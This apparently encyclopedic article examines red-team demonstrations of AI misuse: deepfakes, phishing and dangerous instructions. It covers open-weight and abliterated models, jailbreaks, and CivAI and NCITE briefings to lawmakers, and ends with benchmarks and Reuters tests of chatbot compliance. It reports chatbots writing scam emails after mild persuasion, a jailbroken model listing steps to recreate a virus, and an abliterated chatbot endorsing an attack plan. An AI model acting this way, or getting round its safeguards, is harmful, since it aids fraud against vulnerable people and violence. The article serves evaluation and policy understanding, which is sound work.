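# Deepfakes, phishing and dangerous instructions from publicly available AI models: what red-team demonstrations show

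## Publicly available models, their safeguards and three kinds of misuse

In a red-team demonstration of AI misuse, people with no harmful intent show that an AI system can produce something harmful. A red team acts as an attacker to find weaknesses, a practice AI researchers adopted from the military and computer security. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have staged these demonstrations for lawmakers, company staff and the public, often with AI models that anyone can obtain. Three kinds recur: a live imitation of someone's face or voice, a fraudulent message good enough that people click on it, and step-by-step instructions for a dangerous task. To judge what a demonstration proves, readers need some knowledge of how the models work, who controls them after release, and what safeguards should stop them from helping.

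### How a generative model produces text, speech and images

The systems in these demonstrations are generative models, programs that produce new text, sound or pictures resembling the examples they learned from. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, describes the training method, called deep learning. The developer passes billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and these corrections add up over weeks or months. The connection strengths, called weights, are numbers that hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

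A language model writes an email or a page of instructions one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next word or fragment is, given the text so far, and picks one. This procedure favours plausible text, which is often but not always true. Image and sound models learn in the same way from pictures and recordings. A voice-cloning model takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new sentences with that person's pitch, accent and rhythm. Face-swapping software uses photographs to redraw one person's face over another person's movements.

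This first stage of training takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the resulting weights using far less data and computing power. Developers use it to teach a model to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, whether to work with a legal archive, handle a minority language or help commit fraud.

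### What the public can obtain

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on its company's computers. People use it through a website, an app or their own software, and every request goes through the company, which can filter, log or block it. The company can also change the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. A model is called closed when the company keeps its weights private.

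A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives as examples Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models. "Open source" is a stricter term, which also requires the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

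Hosted and open-weight models overlap in practice, because many people use an open-weight model through a cloud company that runs it and may have its own logs and filters. Most users have little choice but to do this with the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights) is far too big for home hardware. It considers this a logistical problem rather than real protection, since anyone with enough machines could serve such a model to everyone else from a country that does not object.

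The other publicly available tools are free face and voice software. Bengio and colleagues report that many tools for synthetic media cost little or nothing, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use. Some no longer run on a company's computers. The Russian news report *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон. Новая модель запускается прямо в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that runs in a phone's web browser.

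### Safeguards, and what happens to them after a download

Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. What happens to each safeguard when somebody downloads the model depends on whether it is part of the model itself or runs on the developer's systems.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. Before training, a developer can remove hazardous material from the data so that the model never learns it. During fine-tuning, human raters score the model's answers, and the training reinforces the kinds of answers they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also attack their own models and train them further on the attacks that succeeded.

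Other safeguards surround the model. A product such as ChatGPT consists of one or more models plus ordinary software, some of which screens what the user types and what the model is about to send back. The company also monitors accounts, checking its records for signs of malicious use and closing the accounts responsible. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update on safeguards, compares the combined safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let harm through only where the holes line up.

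Most safeguards no longer apply once someone downloads a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, filters and user bans as safeguards that depend on control over access. A developer cannot impose any of these on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but AISI adds that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. It is harder to restore hazardous knowledge that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful training data resisted later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training. However, that approach works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is therefore more useful against weapons advice than against phishing, since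 a model that can write a business email can also write a dishonest one.

A developer also cannot take back a release. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and a developer who finds a flaw cannot make people install the fix. Some open-weight developers seem to add little protection to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards". They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer.

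A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. It doesn't change the model, and a company that notices one can train or filter against it, after which people look for another. An abliterated model (from "ablation" and "obliteration") is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses. The change is in the weights, so it persists for everyone who uses that copy. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, such copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. The alteration may also make the model perform measurably worse.

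*Guardrails Under Test* also distinguishes what a model can do from what it will do. Capability limits how much help a person could get, and safeguards determine how much of that help a particular user receives. A jailbreak or an abliteration makes a model comply with more requests but does not add to its capabilities. If the model lacked the knowledge to answer a question, a version without safeguards will lack it too, though it may well produce something that looks like an answer.

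### Deepfakes, phishing and dangerous technical guidance

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, groups fake media, phishing emails and harmful advice as malicious use of generative AI, though the three have less in common than that label suggests. The briefing warns that no current system is immune to such use.

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. In a real-time deepfake, software generates the face or voice during a live call, so the deepfake can respond to the other person. *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*, from the US non-profit CivAI, advertises a Deepfake Sandbox where visitors can make a harmless deepfake of themselves in a few seconds.

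In a phishing message, the sender poses as a trustworthy source to get the recipient to open a link, pay money or give away a password. Many employers send harmless versions to their own staff, such as an email about a change to the holiday calendar with a link to a short lesson on phishing. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an example from a research project, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an AI-generated profile of the target. The message compliments a researcher on a recent paper about phishing, proposes a collaboration, and includes a link and an application deadline.

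Dangerous technical guidance means instructions, explanations or troubleshooting that would help someone carry out a seriously harmful task, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Harmless guidance can take the same form. A soufflé recipe, for example, lists ingredients and steps in order, and a chatbot can answer further questions if the soufflé doesn't rise.

For a deepfake call or a phishing message to do harm, it has to fool a person. Somebody must receive it, take it for real and then act on it. The content need not be accurate or even especially good, provided it holds up for the length of a call or for the few seconds that a busy reader gives to an email, and an attacker who fails with one recipient can try the next. By the same token a flawless fake can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, for instance because the recipient rings back on a number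 they already know. (Some deepfakes do harm without deceiving anyone. Sexual images of a real person are the main case, and Bengio and colleagues note that labelling them as synthetic does not undo the injury.)

To be useful, dangerous instructions must be correct and the reader must be able to carry them out. Unlike deepfakes and phishing, they don't need to deceive anyone. *Guardrails Under Test* remarks that "confident nonsense carries no uplift", where uplift is how much more often people succeed at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Even with correct instructions, the reader may fail for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill. For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues consider it still difficult to tell how much such material barriers hold people back.

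Each kind of misuse therefore calls for different evidence. Researchers have to observe recipients to find out whether a phishing message works. For instructions, they need an expert to check them and then an untrained person to try them.

### How capable public models are in late 2026

When Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, AI models could already routinely converse fluently in many languages and produce photorealistic images. The leading models have since begun to do long technical tasks. By September, according to Mozilla, the best closed models could complete tasks of eight to twelve hours. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can build a complete cyberattack tool on its own.

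The strongest public models are closed, and the open-weight ones follow a few months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores language models from different years on one scale. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

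Other measurements mostly give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's mid-2026 range. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions that are already public.

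The protection that a lag of three to seven months gives depends on the kind of misuse. It gives almost none against phishing, because the tailored email that Bengio and colleagues reproduce came from a 2024 model, and open-weight models passed that standard long ago. The lag may matter more for technical guidance, since a stronger model is more likely to get a difficult procedure right, and AISI regards the interval as time for defenders to prepare. The figures are of little use for deepfakes because they come from tests of language models, not of the software that imitates faces and voices.

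## How red-team demonstrations are run and what kind of evidence they are

In most demonstrations of AI misuse, the presenter chooses a task and a model that either has no safeguards or has safeguards they can bypass. They then run the task in front of an audience, such as a congressional committee or a single reporter, who may get to type their own requests. This shows that at least one model produced the output on at least one occasion. Researchers need other methods to learn how often that happens or whether anyone could do harm with the result.

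### Demonstrations and other ways to study misuse

Demonstrations are most similar to benchmarks, in which researchers put a fixed set of requests to many models and grade all the answers, including refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* reports on a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Its staff had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and they tested 26 of them. They submitted each request once, with no jailbreak and no retry after a refusal, and varied the reason they gave for asking. Because they counted failures as well as successes, they could work out how often each model complied and compare the models. They treat their figures as a lower bound, since a real user would try again. A demonstration overstates how often models comply, because the presenter has normally found something that works beforehand.

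In a field experiment on phishing, researchers send people messages under conditions close to ordinary life and count what the recipients do, whereas nobody acts on the answers in a benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) compares how often people clicked when 101 participants were sent four kinds of email. These were ordinary scam emails, which served as a control, and emails written by human experts, by an AI system alone, and by AI with a person's help.

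For dangerous instructions, the equivalent is a controlled trial in which some participants get the model and others do not. Anthropic ran several in which participants had up to two days to plan a hypothetical attempt to acquire a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude. Anthropic reasoned that a model's quiz score reveals too little, and that the fair comparison is with the internet, the most accessible alternative. The difference between the groups measures uplift, though only for planning on paper.

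Only a real incident shows that someone with harmful intent used AI, but investigators can rarely establish what that person would have done without it. *Guardrails Under Test* also points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and cover only the cases that led to a charge.

Demonstrations can easily be mistaken for evidence of real attacks. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about a staged demonstration in Congress, not an attack. The entry belongs in the monitor, which covers hazards as well as actual harm, but anyone who counted entries to estimate how often terrorists use AI would wrongly include this briefing.

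### CivAI's public tools and private briefings

Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded CivAI in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. It makes interactive software instead of writing research papers. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings, on subjects from elder fraud to biological risk. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, its audiences have included staff of the US standards agency NIST, law enforcement officials in the Washington area, a working group of state lawmakers and the retirement organisation AARP.

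The public can try a tool for each of the three kinds of misuse. With the Deepfake Sandbox, visitors put their own face into a synthetic photograph, then read about the harms of deepfakes and a timeline of future risks. CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* justifies this approach by calling firsthand experience crucial for informed decisions about AI. The tool produces a still picture, so it doesn't test whether a fake would fool someone on a live call.

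In the phishing tool, which accompanies CivAI's *The Future of Phishing*, the visitor names a public or fictional person. The software gathers information about the target, suggests ways to win their trust and writes a tailored email. The page then shows how a link in the sender's signature could lead to a fake login page that captures a password. Limiting the targets stops visitors from using the tool on a neighbour. It probably also makes the software's task easier, since the web holds far more about a celebrity than about most office workers. Nobody receives the email, and CivAI relies on other people's research for the claim that such messages work as well as those written by human experts. StaySafeOnline's *AI and the Future of Phishing*, a page from an online-safety campaign, offers the same tool.

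The third tool, on CivAI's page *How Far Will AI Go?*, generates instructions after the visitor selects a topic, an AI model and a language. CivAI chose topics that are "unethical, but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal", such as hiding an affair with a coworker. The precaution is sensible, but an answer about an affair is weak evidence that the same model would give one about a pathogen, because developers have much stronger reasons to train a model against helping with weapons than against helping with adultery. The page supplements the tool with other material, including CivAI's own estimate of how many people could cause serious harm and two real attacks in which the attacker had consulted an AI system.

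CivAI shows its more alarming demonstrations in private. In early 2024 Ian Krietzberg, a technology reporter for TheStreet, agreed to be the target of one, which he describes in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* (2024). Hansen pasted in the address of Krietzberg's LinkedIn profile and chose a topic. Thirty seconds later he had a 300-word email serving Krietzberg with a subpoena in an invented case about a real colleague. The software also made images of Krietzberg behind bars and holding a gun from a five-year-old profile picture, and cloned his voice from a YouTube interview. CivAI had trained no models for this. Hiregowdara said they had only combined publicly available ones behind a single interface. The demonstration unsettled Krietzberg, even though he noticed that the images and a fake news article were unconvincing on closer inspection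 and none of the information was new to him.

A later demonstration deals with biological weapons. Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, describes Hansen prompting a jailbroken Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which within seconds listed 13 steps for recreating a dangerous virus. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described an app on Hansen's laptop in which two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave what looked like full instructions for making two pathogens. The user could click a button to have the model clarify any step. By then, CivAI had given about two dozen private showings in Washington to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

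CivAI chose the models, the pathogens and the method for bypassing the safeguards, and it keeps the app private to avoid inspiring an attack. TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI had shown them to outside biologists and virologists, and says they found them largely correct. Google replied that it could not verify the research because it had not been able to review it.

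Hansen and Hiregowdara told Pluribus News in May 2025 that they do not pitch particular policies and aim to give lawmakers a "foundational education". TIME nevertheless called the app a lobbying tool. CivAI's stated goal is a world that holds AI developers responsible for the harm they cause to others. *Press*, CivAI's list of its media appearances, includes an August 2026 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal that argues for policies on powerful open-weight models. The founders may well leave legislation out of the briefings, but their audience will still hear CivAI's views on what the law should be.

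At one of the Washington meetings, senior staff in a congressional office told CivAI that a major AI company's lobbyists had visited two weeks earlier and said that guardrails prevented exactly the behaviour being demonstrated. A single working example can refute a claim that something cannot happen, but only for the models shown, and the lobbyists may have had newer ones in mind.

### The House session of 22 April 2026

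The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) is a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Its web pages carry a notice that its views are not necessarily the department's official policy. On 22 April 2026, NCITE researchers and students showed members of Congress what AI models do once their safeguards have been removed. The fullest public account is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a press release that reproduces Politico's report on the session.

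In the closed session, the presenters explained the difference between "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and abliterated ones. Members then questioned several models, some American and some foreign. Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, with suggestions on where to look for the victim. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models also answered questions about making a nuclear bomb.

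NCITE gave reporters written research in which users had asked both a censored and an abliterated model for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington and hurt as many people as possible. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Giving both models the same request is a simple experimental control, since it rules out the possibility that any model would have answered. The comparison would isolate the effect of the safeguards if the abliterated model were an altered copy of the censored one, but Politico names neither, so its readers cannot tell whether the two also differed in size, age or maker.

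NCITE chose the models and concealed their names. Members chose at least some of the tasks, which was a strength of the session because presenters cannot prepare answers to questions made up on the spot. Neither Politico nor NCITE's own account (2026) mentions an expert check of what the models produced. Politico describes a briefing open to all House lawmakers, but NCITE later wrote that the April session was for the 33-member committee.

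The presenters wanted to inform lawmakers, who, in NCITE's account, are still working out how to regulate these tools as they become easier to get. Representative Andy Ogles came away mistaken about where the tools come from. In a video released by committee Republicans, he spoke of software available on "kind of the black market". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* corrected him, reporting that people download abliterated models from Hugging Face, which openly listed more than 6,000 of them in May 2026. The mistake matters for policy because restricting downloads from a public website, unlike policing a black market, raises questions about the site's other users.

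NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers and eight students for an all-day exhibition, which the committee hosted ahead of the anniversary of the September 11 attacks. At seven laptop stations, visitors could see how abliterated models might help to radicalise people, acquire resources, propose targets, create propaganda and predict the outcome of an attack (NCITE, 2026). Three congressional staffers got one chatbot to plan a terrorist attack, then asked whether they should go through with it, and the chatbot answered yes. The staffers reacted with disbelief, and one called it "a real wake-up call".

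### Why presenters prefer a live showing

Pedro Allende, Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, attended in September and gave the usual reason: "Seeing is believing". In Allende's view, a briefing paper cannot replace typing in a plan and watching the answer appear. Hansen had made a similar case to Krietzberg two years earlier, saying that policymakers had heard about AI fraud "a bajillion times" but that it affects them differently when they are the target and can interact with the software. Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, took CivAI's training tool to election officials in all 15 counties and told Pluribus News that more people now say they really get it.

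The case for these demonstrations is partly about evidence as well as emotion. Hansen described the experience as "not falsifiable because it's happening right there", apparently meaning that the audience can see nobody is faking it. An audience that types its own requests can reasonably rule out a prepared recording. Hiregowdara's hope that lawmakers will act on the present state of the technology, rather than an outdated impression of it, is also reasonable. NCITE's Sam Hunter said that some representatives had not seen such models before and were surprised that they exist and are so easy to obtain. Using a model for ten minutes may correct that kind of belief better than reading a report.

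CivAI goes further and calls its demonstrations a form of evidence that is "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Users cannot dispute that the software produced a particular output, but interacting with it does not help them judge whether that output would work outside the demonstration. Krietzberg's reaction is a useful warning, because it was much stronger than what he learned could explain. A vivid demonstration may affect an expert who already knew the facts about as much as a newcomer who cannot assess them.

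### Selective showing, older models and interests

An audience sees only the attempts that the presenter chose to show. If a prompt gets past a model's safeguards once in 20 tries on average, a presenter who tries it *n* times beforehand has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of at least one success, which is 64 per cent after 20 tries and 95 per cent after 60. An audience shown only a success cannot tell whether the model complies every time. This matters most with a jailbroken hosted model, whose safeguards may usually work, and much less with an abliterated one. It also matters less than it first appears for an attacker's prospects, because attackers can retry too, provided they can recognise a good answer. But a success without a count of the failures is almost useless for comparing two companies' safeguards.

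TIME notes that the leading companies have tightened the safeguards on their newer and more powerful models, so a failure of an older model's safeguards reveals little about the latest ones. A company can also retire a hosted model, so a demonstration may involve a model that the public can no longer use. In CivAI's favour, Gross had watched a jailbroken Claude 4.0 Sonnet comply months before TIME published its story about the older models. A stronger model whose safeguards fail is also likely to give better instructions than a weaker one.

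Most people who stage or promote these demonstrations stand to gain from the audience's alarm. CivAI campaigns on AI risk. NCITE depends on Homeland Security money under a ten-year agreement that began in 2020, and it gave a demonstration to the committee that oversees the department. The committee's release called the session bipartisan, but ran under the line "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook". Six days after the session, Bluhm (2026) wrote in *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New*, a post on the website of the AI security company HiddenLayer, that the threat was not new and that what mattered was how readers defended against it. Developers also stage demonstrations, which can advertise a model's quality while showing its danger. According to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos, a model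 known for its hacking ability, live to the same committee while officials were weighing which agencies should have access to it.

These interests don't make the output on the screen less real, but they affect what the presenter leaves out, such as failed requests, nonsensical answers and the comparison with a search engine. A presenter with a cause has little reason to spend a short meeting on those, so a visitor who wants to know about them has to ask.

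### The dilemma of disclosure

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. Publishing instructions for a pathogen would make them available to everyone, so presenters keep the details private and outsiders cannot check the claim. A Google spokesperson told TIME that an expert on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should assess both the prompts and the responses, and that the company could not confirm the research's accuracy without access to it.

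The same difficulty arises when an expert runs the demonstration. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times investigation from April 2026, reports on conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had with leading chatbots. Esvelt shared some of them with the newspaper and withheld others as too dangerous. If he judged rightly, readers will never see the most worrying evidence. The companies disputed the conclusion, and Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* gives their position that the tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm. The public has no way to settle the disagreement.

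Concealing a model's name also makes a demonstration harder to check. NCITE had an obvious reason not to advertise which abliterated models work best for planning an attack, but an outside expert who does not know which model answered Garbarino cannot test whether its advice on other subjects is any good.

Presenters can make their evidence partly checkable without publishing dangerous answers. One way is to show everything to independent specialists and publish their verdict. CivAI showed its material to specialists, but its case would be stronger if they had put their names to a written assessment. Tech Against Terrorism published its totals, its categories of misuse and its method of comparing answers with web searches. Readers can criticise that method without seeing the answers themselves. Harmless substitutes, such as CivAI's public instructions tool, can be disclosed in full, but they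 test something else. The conflict between openness and safety is much milder for phishing and deepfakes, because a researcher can describe a fake email in detail without giving criminals anything they lack.

AI companies also ask people to trust claims they cannot fully check. *Guardrails Under Test* criticizes developers for measuring safety in private, against their own standards, with no obligation to publish the results. When lobbyists assure a congressional office that the guardrails work and a non-profit then demonstrates on a laptop that they do not, the staff cannot check either side's full record, though the non-profit has at least shown them a working example.

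### The six premises between a demonstration and a risk

A demonstration usually comes with the conclusion, stated or implied, that publicly available AI models are making serious harm more likely. To draw that conclusion from the demonstration, a person has to accept six premises.

1. The model complies with the harmful request.
2. Its output is convincing, if it is a fake or a phishing message, or correct, if it is a set of instructions.
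3. The output works on real people, or in a novice's hands.
4. It works better than what was available anyway.
5. Somebody with harmful intent uses it.
6. Existing defences do not stop that person.

Doubts about the individual premises add up. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all six together a chance of about 26 per cent. A low figure need not be reassuring, because a fraudster can send thousands of messages and needs only a few to succeed, and one success with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

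A live demonstration is enough to show that a particular model complies with a particular request. This is unsurprising for an abliterated model, because someone altered it so that it would comply. The new information for the audience at the House session was that such models exist and are free.

An audience can partly judge whether the output is convincing. Josh Lowenthal, a California assemblyman who lent CivAI his likeness, found the clones of his voice and image "strikingly accurate", and few people are better placed to judge. But he knew that they were fakes, which a victim would not. A layperson cannot tell whether instructions are correct by seeing them on a screen. Evans reported that the models "gave answers" about nuclear bombs, which shows that they complied but not that the answers were correct. An expert presenter can offer stronger evidence. In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for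 help in assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death and, Dance reports, got accurate instructions. Esvelt put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box to a White House meeting. The box was much better evidence than a printout because it showed that the materials could be obtained, at least by a genetic engineer such as Esvelt.

A demonstration doesn't test the output on an unsuspecting recipient or a novice trying to follow the steps, so it provides no evidence that the output works in practice. It also has no control group to show that AI made the difference. According to Gross, the model that Hansen prompted drew on a few public research papers. Hansen argues that finding those papers and turning them into a plan is the hard part, and that the model removes it. Sceptics reply that a determined person could manage with a search engine.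 Tech Against Terrorism tried to settle this for its own benchmark by running equivalent web searches, collecting what a competent person would have found in a comparable time, and grading the difference. A presenter could make the same comparison in front of an audience, using a second laptop with only a web browser.

Hunter worries most about the encouragement that some abliterated models give. He told NPR that they respond to violent plans with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears what that could do to a person with no other social connection. If he is right, a model could contribute to an attack even if it gave the attacker no useful information. The staffers saw a chatbot give this kind of encouragement when it endorsed a massacre. They were appalled, but their reaction doesn't show how an isolated and angry person would respond.

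The committee's release says that extremists are increasingly turning to models without guardrails. That may be true, but a demonstration in which members of Congress type prompts into a laptop is not evidence of it. NPR found growing anecdotal evidence of misuse and noted that a fuller picture is hard to get because the models run privately on people's own machines. *Guardrails Under Test* summarises the sceptical case, which is that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. The paper accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a free model that never refuses and keeps no records for anyone to inspect fits that description well. This is a reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it does not show that they have done so on any scale.

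The last premise concerns what the presenter leaves out of the demonstration. A real phishing email, for instance, has to get past a spam filter. Hansen himself told Gross that recreating the virus would still take many challenging steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials.

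## Whether public models comply with harmful requests

For a demonstration to show a risk, the first condition is that the model complies, meaning it gives the help a user asked for instead of refusing or changing the subject. Compliance is easy to test because researchers only have to send requests and read the replies. The results depend heavily on which model they test, how they ask and whether they try again after a refusal.

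### What a refusal or an answer reveals

A refusal does not show that a model is unable to do what was asked. For example, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and that only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, published a comparison in which Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

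A model that complies with a harmful request does not necessarily give a correct answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, tested leading models on realistic cybersecurity tasks and found that they complied at high rates but were only moderately accurate. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 showed a wider gap between compliance and success. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. In separate tests, it wrote a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12 per cent of attempts. That rate might be enough for a criminal, because a failed exploit does little harm to the criminal and the failure is visible, whereas a novice with a bad recipe for a pathogen cannot quickly tell that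 it is wrong.

Some researchers now grade how useful a model's answer is as well as whether the model gives one. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with law enforcement and policy experts on scenarios for three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. They test whether a model's answers over several turns of conversation give a criminal practical help beyond what the web offers. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that laboratory tests are necessary because fraudsters hide what they do, and reports of AI-assisted fraud do not always name the model or describe how its defences performed.

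### A test of 240 phishing requests

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether six models would comply with requests for help defrauding older people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's Chat v3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each received the same 40 requests, ten in each of four categories. One category asked openly for a phishing message, another asked for a message that a fraudster could use but mentioned no crime, and the other two used simple, widely known ways of getting round a refusal. The researchers wrote sample requests and used a version of Grok to produce variations on them.

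Six models each received 40 requests, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the 240 responses. It counted a response as compliance if it contained a phishing message, even one labelled as educational. It counted a response as a refusal if the model avoided the request by offering advice on spotting scams. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" would have misclassified many of these cases, because models often add a warning to a harmful answer or sidestep a request without explicitly refusing.

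Claude and GPT-5 helped least, while each of the other four models complied at least 70 per cent of the time in one or more categories. Heiding and Lermen consider that level of protection insufficient because users can easily resend or slightly change a request. If each attempt had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 91 per cent of the time.

The exact rates are very uncertain because each category had only ten requests. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 40 and 89 per cent, and even ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a success rate as high as 28 per cent. These ranges are probably too narrow, since many of the requests were variations on the same few examples. The test can distinguish a model that nearly always complies from one that nearly always refuses, but it cannot rank the models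 in between.

The automated grader is another source of error. Heiding and Lermen report no check of its labels against a person's, and it came from the same company as one of the models it graded. It would make the models look worse than they were if it labeled a bland charity appeal a scam, and better if it counted a vague reply as a refusal. Two people could read a few hundred exchanges in a day or so, and comparing their judgments with the grader's would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

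Compliance is harder to interpret for the requests that mentioned no crime. One asked for an urgent appeal for money from a grandchild to a grandparent. A student who has lost a wallet abroad might want the same message, so a model that writes it has not ignored an obvious warning. The test also included no plainly harmless requests for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models that refused most were good at recognising fraud or would have refused many harmless requests too.

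Heiding and Lermen call their results a snapshot, and the companies have since released newer models. Their most general finding, that several leading chatbots of 2025 would write a scam for anyone who reworded the request slightly, has held up best. Some messages obtained by similar methods were later used in a trial with 108 older volunteers.

### What reporters got from the chatbots

Heiding also worked with Reuters reporters, who conversed with the chatbots as ordinary users would. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, covers Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Grok wrote a phishing email on request and, without being asked, suggested making it more urgent. The other five mostly refused when the reporters made clear that they intended fraud, but all of them wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. Four of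 the six also produced fake tax demands or fake text messages from banks.

The chatbots were inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email that would talk older people out of their savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new session, including a request for bank details and a Social Security number. ChatGPT and Meta AI also changed their answers within minutes, while Claude and Gemini kept refusing the same requests. Yet Gemini refused one journalist and helped another with a similar request on the same day. Answers can vary like this because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Reuters that making an AI model was "more like training a dog" than writing ordinary software, since the developer can't give it a set of rules and never knows for certain how it will behave.

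GPT-5 was one of the two most resistant models in the 240-exchange test, but when it refused to write emails that would deceive older people, Reuters reporters got it to comply by politely asking again. Both results can be right because Heiding and Lermen sent each request only once, whereas the reporters continued the conversation. A test without follow-up requests doesn't measure how a model responds to users who persist, as most fraudsters do.

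The Reuters reporters were looking for examples, and collected several dozen emails without publishing how many attempts they had made. Their work shows that it took little effort to get chatbots to comply, but not how often they did. Google said it added safeguards to Gemini after learning of the results, so anyone who repeated the test after that would have been testing a changed version.

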